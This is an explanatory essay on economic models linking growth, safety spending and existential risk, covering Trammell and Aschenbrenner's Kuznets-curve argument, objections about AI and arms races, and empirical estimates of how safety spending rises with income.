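The simulation sets β to 2 for convenience. To find a realistic value, Trammell and Aschenbrenner use a 2024 estimate by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley that $400 billion of well-targeted spending over ten years would reduce the risk of existential catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points, from 1.85%. The 1.85% figure is based on guesses by Toby Ord, but estimating β requires only the proportional fall in risk.

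The calculation has three steps:

1. A fall of 0.1 points from 1.85% multiplies the risk by about 0.946, a reduction of 5.4%.
2. World consumption is about $72.5 trillion a year. If it grows by 2% a year and the interest rate is 5%, ten years of it are worth about $626 trillion today. Spending $400 billion means giving up 0.064% of that, so x is about 0.99936.
3. β is then log(0.946) / log(0.99936), or about 87.

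Since Shulman and Thornley describe their risk reduction as a minimum, 87 is a lower bound if they are right.

This is good evidence that safety spending has diminishing returns. Giving up all consumption could remove at most 100% of the risk, so if giving up the first 0.064% removes 5.4% of it, later spending must remove far less per dollar on average. The conclusion would still hold if Shulman and Thornley had overstated the effect by a factor of up to about 85. Trammell and Aschenbrenner put this margin at three orders of magnitude, which is more than their own figures support.

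The estimate that β is 87 describes only the first few dollars of safety spending, when society has barely begun to buy precautions. If β were 87 at every level of spending, giving up 5% of consumption would remove about 99% of existential risk, which is hard to believe. The chance of long-run survival depends on how well extra precautions work when society already gives up most of its consumption, and nobody has any evidence about that.

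An effectiveness of 87 would also mean that society today is far from the planner's path. With the simulation's other values, the benefit of giving up slightly more consumption for safety would be about 20 times the cost, so a planner would have started spending long ago. Shulman and Thornley likewise argue that governments do far less about existential risk than an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would justify.

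### Does the curve depend on the formula?

A hazard rate with constant α and β is easy to work with but has no deeper justification. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also derive the curve from a model with layers of protection. In this model, each unit of consumption carries a small risk of causing a catastrophe, and society can add safeguards to it that fail independently. If one safeguard fails 10% of the time, two will both fail 1% of the time, and three will all fail 0.1%.

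This gives the hazard rate

δ = A × x × e^(−b(1−x)/x)

up to a constant, where b is larger when each safeguard is more reliable. The fraction (1 − x)/x is the number of safeguards per unit of consumption. Risk again rises while the planner spends nothing and later falls fast enough for survival to be possible when γ is above 1.

In this version, each added layer of safety removes the same percentage of the remaining risk, which makes safety cheaper. So the share consumed falls in proportion to 1/t, much more slowly than in the simulation, and the safety share rises more slowly. Risk still falls faster, at a long-run rate of g × (γ − 1). With g = 2% and γ = 1.5, that is 1% a year instead of 0.4%.

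The assumption that safeguards fail independently is a strong one. They often share a weakness, such as a common power supply or a mistaken theory about the danger, and extra layers then help much less.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also prove results for a broader class of hazard functions, still with γ above 1. If consumption on the planner's path grows without limit, the hazard rate falls to zero, because marginal utility keeps falling and the planner would rather spend more on reducing risk as long as any noticeable risk remains. But survival also requires consumption to grow fast enough. With γ = 1.5, consumption must eventually outpace t². Steady percentage growth always does, but slower growth might not.

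The curve can also arise from *transition risk*, which comes from developing or first deploying a new technology. Here the hazard rate also depends on the speed of technological progress, raised to the power ζ. If technology grows at a constant percentage rate, the speed of progress is proportional to the level of technology, so the planner faces the same problem as before with α + ζ in place of α. The curve then has the same shape, as long as β is greater than α + ζ.

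### Aschenbrenner's original model

In the 2024 model, the planner spends on safety at each moment, and that spending protects people only at that moment. In Aschenbrenner's original model, society accumulates knowledge about safety. Scientists develop ideas for producing either consumption goods or safety goods, such as laboratory protection or better locks on nuclear weapons, and workers use the accumulated ideas to produce those goods.

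*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) similarly treats safety knowledge as a stock in its model of an AI developer, so a month of safety research lowers the risk from every later AI model unless some of the knowledge stops applying as the technology changes.

In Aschenbrenner's hazard formula, C^ε × H^(−β), consumption (C) raises risk and safety goods (H) lower it. He calls ε − β the scale effect. If it is positive, risk grows with the economy unless society shifts resources towards safety.

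Long-run growth in this model depends on population growth, because a larger population has more scientists. If the population grows at a rate n, output per person in each sector grows at r × n, where r is smaller when new ideas quickly become harder to find. Different values of ε, β and r lead to very different futures.

When the scale effect is negative, meaning that safety goods reduce risk more strongly than consumption raises it, the best safety share can rise or fall. It approaches 100% only if γ is above 1 + (β − ε) × (1 + 1/r). Suppose β − ε is 0.5 and r is 1, so the threshold is 2. If γ is 1.5, the planner lets the safety share shrink towards zero. Risk still disappears, because a shrinking share of a growing economy produces enough safety goods.

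When the scale effect is positive but moderate, risk follows the Kuznets curve, rising at first and then falling once people are rich enough to move many workers and scientists into safety.

**Strong positive scale effect.** If research also has fast-diminishing returns, society may be unable to prevent an eventual catastrophe. Suppose it holds consumption per person constant and devotes everything else to safety. Total consumption still grows at the rate n, because there are more people, and safety output can grow at no more than (1 + r) × n in the long run. The hazard rate then changes by

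ε × n − β × (1 + r) × n

each year. With population growth of 1%, β = 1 and r = 1, an ε of 1.5 lets risk fall by 0.5% a year. If ε is 3, risk rises by 1% a year even under this extreme policy. Weaker research can have the same effect. With ε still at 1.5, cutting r from 1 to 0.2 turns the fall of 0.5% into a rise of 0.3%.

The 2024 model has no such doomed case once γ is above 1, because Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that β is above α. In both models, survival depends on whether precautions can keep up with danger while people maintain their standard of living. In the earlier model, whether they can depends on how productive research is. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that precautions can keep up, and ask whether a planner would choose to take them.

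### Thorstad's objection

According to *Summary*, Thorstad thinks that if technology rather than consumption drives the worst risks, the original model gives no strong reason to expect them to fall.

The objection exposes a gap in the formula C^ε × H^(−β), which has no separate term for dangerous knowledge. The formula assigns the same risk to two societies with the same consumption and safety output, even if one can engineer a deadly virus and the other has only steam engines. Total consumption is a poor measure of the danger because making one virus takes very little of an economy's output. This is true even if, as a defender could reply, knowledge does no harm until someone uses it.

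Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) accept the broader point in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad, 2022) that people have mostly asserted the time of perils hypothesis without a strong defence.

The new model escapes the objection as Thorstad stated it. If two societies consume the same fraction of what they could, the more advanced one faces more risk, and risk keeps rising for as long as that fraction stays the same. The case for an eventual fall in risk now depends on a rich planner's willingness to pay for precautions, rather than on consumption being the source of the danger.

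The same doubt applies to whether those precautions work. With β above α, a society that holds consumption constant and spends all its new wealth on safety becomes steadily safer, whatever it invents. Someone who worries about dangerous knowledge has reason to question this. A ban deprives society of a technology's benefits but may not stop a small group from using it in secret, and spending more on enforcement may not help enough if each new invention makes such a group more powerful.

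Even a small risk that no precaution can remove would change the result. If the hazard rate could never fall below 0.01% a year, for example, long-run survival would be impossible even if the planner gave up almost all consumption. Trammell and Aschenbrenner exclude this case even from their more general results by assuming that risk disappears when society devotes all its resources to safety.

Both models also assume a single planner, so neither resolves the concern about arms races raised in the forum discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*. If some countries refuse to give up a dangerous technology, each sacrifice by the others removes less of the world's risk, so β should be lower in the model.

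## Does faster growth make a catastrophe less likely?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that faster technological progress usually makes an existential catastrophe less likely in the long run, even if it makes the next few decades more dangerous. Their argument is stronger for state risk, which lasts as long as a dangerous technology exists, than for transition risk, which comes from developing the technology. It depends on safety measures keeping up with growth.

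### Less time at each level of danger

Suppose the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, and technology will eventually pass through every level. Faster growth then shortens the time society spends at each level without changing the hazard rate there. At 2% growth, technology takes about 35 years to double. If the hazard rate averages 0.1% a year during that time, the doubling adds 0.035 to cumulative risk. At 4% growth, the doubling takes about 17 years and adds 0.017.

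Trammell and Aschenbrenner express this by adding up risk over levels of technology instead of over years:

X = ∫ (δ(A) / Ȧ) dA

Here δ(A) is the hazard rate at technology level A, and Ȧ is how much technology improves each year. Dividing by a larger Ȧ makes the risk at each level smaller.

A burst of growth that leaves technology permanently ahead of its old path lowers cumulative risk if that risk was finite to begin with. If it was infinite, a catastrophe was already certain, and a temporary burst doesn't change that. A permanent rise in the speed of progress, however, can make survival possible. For example, if the hazard rate is 1/A, where A is the level of technology, cumulative risk is infinite when A grows linearly but finite when it grows with the square of time.

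Permanent stagnation makes a catastrophe certain, because the hazard rate stays at its current level for ever. Returning to an earlier stage of development doesn't help either. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard rate might be much lower than today's, but people would have to live through the past century's nuclear standoffs and dirty industrialisation again.

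Even if a planner chooses the best safety policy, growth can be too slow for survival. With the simulation's values, survival is possible only if technology eventually grows faster than the fifth power of time. If technology grows as t⁵, its growth rate is 5% in year 100 and 0.5% in year 1,000, so growth can slow, but only gradually.

Even if a catastrophe is certain to happen eventually, stagnation can postpone it. Suppose γ is 0.5, which makes long-run survival impossible. A society that stopped at the simulation's 1949 technology would face a hazard rate of 0.024% a year and could expect to last about 4,200 years, compared with about 200 years if it kept growing. In the discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a commenter asked whether the expected number of future lives matters more than the chance of surviving indefinitely. Aschenbrenner replied that a future in which humanity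 survives for a very long time is far more valuable than any future in which catastrophe is inevitable.

### A ten-year leap

In the simulation, the hazard rate is about 0.1% a year in 2024 and grows by 2% of its value each year until 2049. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine that technology suddenly leaps ten years ahead in 2024, improving by about 22%, and then carries on growing at 2% a year. Society skips the risk it would have faced over those ten years:

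0.001 × ∫₀¹⁰ e^(0.02t) dt = 0.05 × (e^0.2 − 1) ≈ 0.011

Cumulative risk falls from about 0.43 to 0.42. The chance of long-run survival rises by a factor of e^0.011, from 65% to about 65.7%.

People alive then would see the hazard rate rise from 0.10% to 0.12% a year, and might well think the leap was a mistake. In their conference slides, Trammell and Aschenbrenner ask whether this creates an "illusion of risky growth". They also note that someone who cares mainly about the short term has a reason to slow technology down.

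The gain depends on technology staying ahead of its old path. If technology rose 22% above that path for ten years and then fell back to it, society would save no time. The hazard rate would be 22% higher during the boom, adding about 0.002 to cumulative risk. After 2049, when the planner has begun to give up consumption for safety, the same boom would instead lower the hazard rate by about 4% while it lasted, because richer people would take more precautions.

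All of the gain from the 2024 leap comes from the time saved, since the planner isn't yet spending anything on safety. Once safety spending has begun, the prospect of faster growth also makes society safer straight away, because a richer future is more valuable and the planner gives up more consumption now to protect it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that a permanent rise in the level of technology affects safety policy about as much as a similar percentage cut in the planner's discount rate. Growth could therefore have some of the effect that philosophers hope to achieve by persuading people to care more about the future.

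### Risk from developing new technology

The philosopher Nick Bostrom appears to have introduced the distinction between state and transition risk, according to *State vs. step risk*, a forum reference page. An asteroid strike is a state risk. One is more likely by 2030 than by 2029 because there is another year in which it could happen. To illustrate transition risk, Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball destroys civilisation. Drawing faster brings out any black ball sooner but doesn't change whether the urn contains one.

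A commenter on Aschenbrenner's draft compared the problem to whether to walk or run in the rain. Running keeps a person drier because less rain falls on them on the way. But if the raindrops hung still, the person would hit the same number at any speed.

To cover both kinds of risk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner multiply the hazard rate by the speed of progress raised to the power ζ. When ζ is 0, all the risk is state risk. When ζ is above 0, new technologies are dangerous to develop, and ζ determines whether developing several of them at once is more or less dangerous than developing them one after another.

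With no policy response, doubling the speed of progress multiplies the hazard rate by 2^ζ but halves the time spent at each level of technology. Total risk therefore changes by a factor of 2^(ζ−1). It falls if ζ is below 1, stays the same if ζ is 1, and rises if ζ is above 1. In Jones's Russian roulette model, ζ is 1. Each experiment carries a fixed chance of disaster, so total risk depends only on the number of experiments.

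If all the risk comes from development, stopping it completely is safest, because society never runs the later experiments. Faster growth can still be safer than slow growth, because a society that grows slowly still runs every experiment eventually.

The danger that would remain if growth stopped depends on how much of today's risk is state risk. One commenter on the 2019 draft expected risk to fall sharply, because nobody would be inventing anything dangerous. The commenter started from Toby Ord's estimate of a roughly 19% chance of a human-caused catastrophe within a century and removed the risks that depend mostly on future technology, which left 0.3% to 4%. Someone replied that Ord's figure already includes dangers he expects later in the century. They put the current rate at about 1% per century, mostly from nuclear stockpiles and an unstable climate, and thought halting growth would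 lower it only to about 0.8%. Both sets of numbers are guesses. If the risk stayed at 0.8% per century, a catastrophe would eventually be certain, but the expected wait would be about 12,500 years.

### How policy changes the effect of speed

A planner who sees faster and more dangerous development will give up more consumption for safety. Once safety spending has begun, the best share to consume is proportional to Ȧ^(−ζ/(β+γ−1)), if the value of the future stays the same. After this response, the risk at each level of technology is proportional to

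Ȧ^(ζ(γ−1)/(β+γ−1) − 1)

Faster progress lowers total risk when this exponent is negative, which means when

ζ < 1 + β / (γ − 1)

With the simulation's β of 2 and γ of 1.5, the threshold rises from 1 to 5. The table shows the effect of doubling the speed of progress over a short range of technology.

| ζ | Total risk with no policy response | Total risk when the planner responds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Falls 50% | Falls 50% |
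| 0.5 | Falls 29% | Falls 46% |
| 1 | Unchanged | Falls 43% |
| 1.5 | Rises 41% | Falls 38% |
| 2 | Doubles | Falls 34% |

Without a policy response, doubling the speed in the bottom row would make each year four times as dangerous. But the planner cuts the consumed share by about 43%, which limits the rise in the hazard rate to 32%. Total risk falls because society spends only half as long at each level.

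The threshold is lower when γ is higher, and is about 1.7 when γ = 4. Cutting consumption becomes painful more quickly when γ is high, so the planner responds less to the extra danger. A high γ therefore makes long-run survival easier but weakens the case for speeding up growth.

This result depends on one safety effort protecting against several experiments at once. Suppose two experiments each carry some risk, and halving that risk requires halving consumption. People must halve their consumption for two periods if the experiments happen one after the other, but for only one if they happen together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give wastewater monitoring as a realistic example, since one system can detect an outbreak from any number of laboratories. Protective equipment is different, because every laboratory needs its own. They say their formula overemphasises the savings from shared precautions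 and is not a thorough study of transition risk.

The higher threshold also applies only after the planner starts spending on safety, which happens around 2049 in the simulation. Until then, the threshold is still 1, so policy provides no reason to speed up risky development today.

### The growth rate that minimises risk

In the December 2025 revision, Trammell and Aschenbrenner put more emphasis on the balance between the two kinds of risk. They criticise earlier research for assuming that stagnation is perfectly safe. They argue that if any risky technology already exists, growth can reduce the danger by bringing forward both technical solutions and the wealth that makes people willing to pay for safety. When growth is below the rate that minimises risk, faster growth can give society both more consumption and less cumulative risk.

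2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary for business executives, quotes several passages from the revision. In one, Trammell and Aschenbrenner explain that faster growth raises transition risk if the hazard rate is strictly convex in the rate of experimentation, meaning that each extra experiment run at the same time adds more danger than the one before. The best growth rate may then be finite, but it is above zero as long as there is any state risk.

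Suppose that ζ is 2 and that, at 2% growth, a given stretch of technology carries a state risk of 0.08 and a transition risk of 0.02. Doubling the growth rate then halves the state risk and doubles the transition risk.

| Growth rate | State risk | Transition risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| 2% | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| 4% | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 8% | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
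| 16% | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.17 |

The safest rate here is 4%, so a society growing at 2% should speed up. If the two risks at 2% growth were swapped, with 0.02 from existing technology and 0.08 from development, the safest rate would be 1% and the society should slow down. The safest rate is above zero in both cases, so a society can't tell from that alone whether it is growing too fast or too slowly.

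2PM draws a much stronger conclusion, that speed is the only way to reduce exposure once danger exists. This doesn't follow from the passages it quotes. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say the safest growth rate may easily be high, but whether it is higher than today's rate depends on the size of the two kinds of risk, which nobody has measured.

### When safety does not keep up

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample to their own conclusion, in which safety policy ignores technology altogether. The hazard rate is A × x, where x now stands for policies and tools that make the world safer at a fixed pace, whatever happens to technology:

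x = (1 + t)^(−2)

If technology grows as (1 + t)^0.5, the hazard rate is (1 + t)^(−1.5). Cumulative risk totals 2, and the chance of long-run survival is e^(−2), or about 14%. If technology grows as (1 + t)^1.5, the hazard rate is (1 + t)^(−0.5). Cumulative risk reaches 18 after 99 periods and keeps growing without limit, so the chance of long-run survival is zero.

Stagnation would be the safest of the three paths. If technology stayed at its starting level of 1, cumulative risk would be only 1 and the chance of survival about 37%. Laws and safety tools keep improving on their own in this counterexample, so slower growth gives them time to catch up. Stagnation is fatal in the main model because only growth makes society safer there.

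Real safety policy probably falls between these extremes. Richer countries can pay for better laboratories and faster vaccine production, but negotiating a treaty or building trust between rivals may take years no matter how rich the countries are.

Carl Shulman, who co-wrote the estimate of how well safety spending works, thinks that assuming a single planner removes nearly all of the problem. A planner for the whole world would build no nuclear arsenals, would have prepared for a new coronavirus after SARS, and would spend far more on AI safety. In reality, each country bears only part of the harm it risks causing and receives only part of the benefit from its precautions. Countries may also take catastrophic risks because they fear conquest.

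The planner model can represent part of this objection. Suppose there are 20 equal countries, and each counts only its own citizens' share of the benefit, a twentieth, when it decides how much to spend on safety. With the simulation's values, the long-run hazard rate at each level of technology would be about 11 times as high as under a world planner. It would still fall by 0.4% a year, so the Kuznets curve would remain but be much more dangerous.

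Fear of conquest is a more serious problem, because it can lead countries to spend their growing wealth on military competition that makes the world more dangerous. The planner model does not include this kind of spending. If it increased the danger as fast as other spending reduced it, the hazard rate might never fall.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that poor policy could weaken or reverse their result, and they cite Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* as evidence that current policy is far from optimal. But they argue that policy only needs to become good eventually for growth to help, and that slower growth lowers cumulative risk only if the policy failure is severe and lasting enough to outweigh the benefits of growth. Shulman's examples of arms races and neglected pandemic preparations suggest that such a failure is possible, but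 they don't show how long it would last or whether slower growth would shorten it.

### The next few decades and AI

In November 2019, a commenter called riceissa raised another objection in the discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*. The draft's graphs covered hundreds of years, while discussions of AI risk usually concern the next 20 to 100. Over the first 100 years of one graph, faster growth seemed to raise the risk of extinction.

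The 2024 simulation has the same feature. A ten-year leap lets society skip the years from 2024 to 2034, but by any later date it has also faced ten extra years from further along the curve. Over the period up to 2100, for example, it swaps the risk of 2024 to 2034 for the higher risk of 2100 to 2110. The hazard rate doesn't return to its 2024 level until 2149, so the leap reduces risk only over a horizon of roughly a century or more.

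One reply to riceissa noted that faster growth would compress the curve into a shorter time, and that advanced AI might bring such growth. If technology in the simulation grew by 20% a year instead of 2%, risk would peak within about two and a half years and later fall by 4% a year. But the simulated planner can change safety policy instantly, whereas governments would have to recognise the danger and agree on precautions within those few years. This makes the counterexample in which policy moves at its own pace more relevant.

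The same reply accepted that the long-term benefits of growth may never appear if AI arrives in the next 50 to 100 years and settles humanity's fate. Riceissa also asked about two arguments for slower growth. Wei Dai, a writer on AI safety, argues that safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI and currently receives less effort, so slower growth gives people more time to address the risk. The reply to this was that the resources spent on safety matter more than the time available, and that extra years may not help a poor and reckless society. The second argument, from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, is that work on unsafe AI is easier to divide among many people than work on safe AI, and benefits more from extra computing power.

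In the simulation, stopping technological progress for ten years from 2024 would expose society to ten more years at a hazard rate of about 0.1%. That would add 0.01 to cumulative risk and lower the chance of survival by about 0.65 percentage points, and the same peak in risk would still lie ahead. But if people used those years to learn how to make later technology safer, and this cut the remaining risk by more than about 2.3%, the pause would raise the chance of survival overall. The simulation can't be used to tell whether that would happen, because it leaves out safety knowledge that builds up over time.

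The case for waiting is stronger if current risk is low and the peak is very high. A commenter on the forum post *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* suggested that this may be true of advanced AI, and that stagnation might then be better than growth. Suppose the hazard rate today is 0.01% a year, and crossing the peak carries a 50% chance of catastrophe. A society that stopped growing before the peak would take about 7,000 years to accumulate the same risk. The theorem that permanent stagnation is fatal would still be true, but it would be of little use in deciding what to do this century.

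### Growth in which technologies?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result applies to a balanced acceleration, in which everything that affects risk moves forward equally, so it does not cover speeding up one dangerous technology. They note that supporting vaccines while discouraging methods for engineering pathogens may lower pandemic risk more than speeding up or slowing down all research.

*AI acceleration*, an article in the newsletter Faster, please!, uses the 2024 paper to argue that slowing AI progress may be the biggest risk of all. Its argument is that if developing safe AI takes ten steps, completing them in five years rather than 20 means less time exposed to danger. This holds if the danger comes from the time spent between steps. If each step carries a fixed risk, finishing sooner doesn't change the total risk, and if rushing makes the steps more dangerous, the total rises. Faster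 AI progress is also different from faster progress in everything, because AI's capabilities could improve faster than the tools to control it.

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, growth makes society safer largely by bringing severe regulation sooner. They say their paper is not an argument against regulation, and they mention the investor Marc Andreessen's objections to heavy AI regulation as a view their results don't support. They recommend policies that target particular risks without slowing technological progress in general very much.

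Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, centres his lecture *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 21 May 2026) on the choice between technologies. He says the probability of extinction rises with a society's dangerous capabilities and falls with its defences. In AI, the defences include testing systems before release and research on making them share human aims. Growth is dangerous if capabilities advance much faster than defences. Leigh thinks markets encourage this because companies keep much of the profit from a more capable product, while the benefits of safety go largely to their rivals and to future generations.

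Leigh bases this on economic incentives and doesn't measure how quickly capabilities and defences are growing, but he describes how growth could raise risk even as a society gets steadily richer. He accepts that regulation may slow some kinds of innovation, but argues that it can still leave society better off if it makes extinction less likely. He wants governments to consider how a new technology would affect the hazard rate, as well as jobs and economic growth.

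## Have richer societies in fact spent a larger share on safety?

In the models, growth makes a society safer only if people spend a larger share of their income on safety as they get richer. Economists can't observe whether people do this for extinction risks, but they can for ordinary dangers such as disease, workplace accidents and dirty air. The usual test is the *income elasticity of safety spending*, the percentage by which spending rises when income rises by 1%. If income doubles and the elasticity is 1.5, spending nearly triples and its share of income rises by 41%. If the elasticity is 0.7, spending rises by 62%, but its share falls by 19%.

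Rich countries spend a much larger share of their income on health than they did in the mid-20th century. But most studies that try to isolate the effect of income find an elasticity below 1, so something other than wealth may explain much of the rise.

### Health spending

Hall and Jones put American health spending at 5.2% of consumption plus government purchases in 1950, 9.4% in 1975 and 15.4% in 2000. These percentages are somewhat higher than shares of GDP because they leave investment out of the total. Life expectancy at birth rose from 68.2 to 76.9 years over the same half-century.

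Other rich countries followed a similar path for a while. According to the OECD's *Health expenditure in relation to GDP*, health spending in its mostly rich member countries generally grew faster than their economies during the 1990s and 2000s. The rise in health spending's share of GDP then largely stopped. The average share stayed at about 8.8% from 2013 to 2019, jumped to 9.6% in 2020 and 2021, and was about 9.3% in 2024.

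Over the past 20 years, the average share of GDP spent on health has risen mainly in two steps, in 2009 and 2020. Economies shrank in both years while health spending kept growing. The share therefore jumped when countries became poorer, whereas in the models it rises as they become richer.

The trend varies a good deal by country. Germany's share has risen fairly steadily, reaching 12.3% in 2024, while Italy's has fallen below its pre-pandemic level. Britain's rose from 11.1% in 2024 to 11.4% in 2025 (Xinhua, *Britain's healthcare expenditure up 3.9 pct in 2025*, 2026).

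The slowdown was sharpest in the United States. Health spending was 17.2% of GDP in 2010, and official forecasts implied that it would reach 21.2% by 2024. It reached only 18.0%, so spending that year was nearly $1 trillion below the forecast. Cutler and Klarnet (*Has the United States Bent the Health Care Cost Curve?*, 2026) find no other 14-year period since 1960 in which American health spending grew so slowly relative to GDP. They note that this is surprising if, as Hall and Jones argue, health is a luxury.

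US health spending has started to rise again as a share of GDP. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, an American think tank, summarises the latest government projections in *National Health Expenditures Continue to Rise*. They put the share at 18.4% in 2025, 18.7% in 2026 and 20.6% in 2034. Monthly estimates in Altarum's *HSEI Spending Brief August 2026* are flatter, at 18.3% in both June 2025 and June 2026.

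Most of Hall and Jones's projections put the optimal share of American GDP spent on health above 30% by 2050. If the actual share kept rising after 2034 at the pace the government projects until then, it would be about 24.5% in 2050, or a few points more on Hall and Jones's measure. That would be a large rise, but smaller than the one in their main projection.

A flat share doesn't by itself refute the theory, because a society that valued life more each year could still spend a constant share on health if care became cheap enough. Cutler and Klarnet attribute about 21% of the American slowdown to medical technology that saves money, such as drugs that prevent heart attacks, and about 24% to slower growth in prices. They attribute another 10% to 26% to weaker demand, partly due to stricter insurers and higher charges to patients.

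The same reasoning makes the earlier rise weaker evidence for the theory. Part of that rise came from medical prices, which used to grow 1% to 2% a year faster than general inflation. One explanation is that productivity grows slowly in health care, while hospitals must match wages in other industries. Insurance matters too, because patients who pay little of the bill have less reason to refuse expensive treatment. *Why Have Health Expenditures as a Share of GDP Risen So Much?* (Jones, 2002) reproduces the main American trends with a model in which new treatments cure previously incurable diseases and a programme like Medicare pays for the elderly.

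Ageing has also pushed up the share. Smith, Newhouse and Cuckler (2022), in *Health Care Spending Growth Has Slowed*, found that it still put upward pressure on the share between 2009 and 2019, but that the after-effects of the recession, slower medical inflation and changes in technology more than offset it. The OECD's *Healthcare quality improving but financial pressures rise* (2025) projects that public health spending will grow by 1.5% of GDP on average by 2045, largely because of new technology, ageing and rising expectations of what health care can achieve. Of these three causes, only rising expectations look much like the luxury effect.

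Hall and Jones reply that technology and insurance are incomplete explanations. The share spent on health rose in almost every advanced country, even though their insurance systems differ widely, and companies develop expensive treatments because people are willing to pay for them. On this view, wealth is the underlying cause of the rise and works through technology.

### Isolating the effect of income

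*Income and Health Spending* (Acemoglu, Finkelstein and Notowidigdo, 2013) tested the luxury theory with changes in the price of oil. Between 1970 and 1990, swings in the world price changed incomes more in the parts of the southern United States with large oil reserves than in the parts without. The price should have little effect on how much hospital care people want, except through their incomes, so if hospital spending in oil-rich areas followed the price, income was the likely cause.

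"Income and Health Spending: Evidence from Oil Price Shocks" estimates that the income elasticity of health spending is 0.72, with a 95% confidence interval that reaches up to 1.13. At 0.72, rising income alone would have slightly reduced the share of GDP spent on health. Even at 1.13, income would explain no more than about half a percentage point of the 11-point rise in the American share between 1960 and 2005.

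When a whole nation gets richer, it may develop new treatments or set up a programme like Medicare. Comparing areas with and without oil can't detect the effects of these changes, because they reach both kinds of area. Hall and Jones would expect wealth to work partly through such effects. Acemoglu and colleagues give reasons to think the missing effects are not very large, but they cannot rule them out. They also looked mainly at hospitals, in one region over two decades.

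Other studies' results depend on whether they compare individuals or countries. Richer individuals within a country spend little more on health than poorer ones, and sometimes less, while comparisons between countries often find that health spending rises faster than income (an elasticity above 1). Hall and Jones concede that the evidence on individuals counts against their view. They suspect that insurance hides the effect of income by limiting people's choices, and point out that well-paid people with desk jobs seem to exercise more, even though their time is worth more.

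Publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish some findings more readily than others, may explain some of the higher estimates. *Biases in the healthcare luxury good hypothesis?* combines the results of many earlier studies and finds elasticities from 0.4 to 0.8 after correcting for this bias. *Health Care Expenditure and Income* (2017), which covers 167 countries from 1995 to 2012, also finds an elasticity below 1 at the global level, which makes health care a necessity, though the results vary greatly between groups of countries.

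### The value of a statistical life

Health spending depends on prices, insurance and medical discoveries as well as on people's wish to live longer. The value of a statistical life measures that wish more directly. Economists usually estimate it from the extra pay workers receive for dangerous jobs, or from surveys of what people would pay for a smaller risk of death. The theory holds only if this value grows faster than income.

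Older estimates of the income elasticity of the value of a statistical life conflict. Costa and Kahn followed American workers from 1940 to 1980 and found 1.5 to 1.7, which Hall and Jones round up to 2, while Viscusi and Aldy compared studies from different places and found only 0.5 to 0.6. Later research has narrowed the disagreement without settling it. *Publication Selection and the Income Elasticity of the Value of a Statistical Life* (Doucouliagos, Stanley and Viscusi, 2014) corrected earlier results for publication bias and found 0.25 to 0.63. *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life* (Viscusi and Masterman, 2017) found 0.5 to 0.7 in American studies but slightly above 1 in studies from other countries.

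Kniesner, Viscusi and Ziliak (2010), in *Policy Relevant Heterogeneity in the Value of Statistical Life*, followed the same American workers from year to year to account for lasting differences between them, such as skill or a taste for risk. They estimated an average elasticity of 1.44, with higher values for low-paid workers than for high-paid ones.

These last two results fit the theory's formula for the elasticity, γ + u′C/u. The second term is largest for people who are only a little better off than dead, so a poor population should have a higher elasticity than a rich one with the same γ. But if the American figure of 0.5 to 0.7 is right, γ is below 0.7, and the models predict certain catastrophe.

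The table shows how much the estimates differ. The last column gives the change in health spending's share of income, or in the value of a statistical life relative to income, when income doubles.

| Evidence | What it compares | Income elasticity | Effect of doubling income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and colleagues | Hospital spending in southern US areas | 0.72 | −18% |
| *Biases in the healthcare luxury good hypothesis?* | Earlier studies of health spending, corrected for bias | 0.4 to 0.8 | −34% to −13% |
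| Doucouliagos, Stanley and Viscusi | Earlier estimates for the value of life, corrected for bias | 0.25 to 0.63 | −41% to −23% |
| Viscusi and Masterman | Value of life, American studies | 0.5 to 0.7 | −29% to −19% |
| Viscusi and Masterman | Value of life, studies from other countries | Slightly above 1 | Almost none |
| Kniesner, Viscusi and Ziliak | Value of life, same American workers over time | 1.44 | +36% |
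| Costa and Kahn | Value of life, United States, 1940 to 1980 | 1.5 to 1.7 | +41% to +62% |

Estimates of the value of life depend heavily on whether researchers compare different people or follow a population through time. Workers with higher earning power often choose safer jobs, so it is hard to see how much pay they would demand for a dangerous one. A study over 40 years avoids some of that problem, but its results also reflect other changes, such as better education and longer life expectancy, that may make people value safety more. The long-run studies match the models better, but there are very few of them, and they could also be affected by publication bias.

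### Pollution

Pollution data show whether a danger fell, but not how much people paid to reduce it. Nancy Stokey's 1998 model connects the two. A society that could produce output A with the dirtiest methods available chooses how dirty its methods will be, measured by an index z between 0 and 1. Its output is A × z and its pollution is A × z^β, where β is greater than 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that their formula for the hazard rate is closely analogous to Stokey's.

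A poor society in the model sets z at 1, so its pollution grows as fast as its economy. Beyond some level of income, it starts to choose cleaner methods. When β is 2 and harm is proportional to pollution, each further doubling of potential output reduces pollution by 21% if γ is 2, but increases it by 26% if γ is 0.5. The society gives up a growing share of its output in both cases.

Grossman and Krueger's study of the North American trade agreement used readings from city air monitors. Sulphur dioxide and smoke peaked when a country's annual income was roughly $4,000 to $5,000 per person, in 1985 dollars. In *Economic Growth and the Environment* (1995), they added river pollution, including sewage, heavy metals and loss of oxygen, and found that most of their measures began to improve before income reached $8,000. They warned that the improvement was not automatic and thought it probably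 happened because richer citizens demanded stricter rules.

Harbaugh, Levinson and Wilson tested the curve again in *Reexamining the Empirical Evidence for an Environmental Kuznets Curve* (2002), using a corrected and extended version of the same data on city air. The curve's shape changed with the countries and years they included and the equation they fitted, and they concluded that the data gave little support to an upside-down U.

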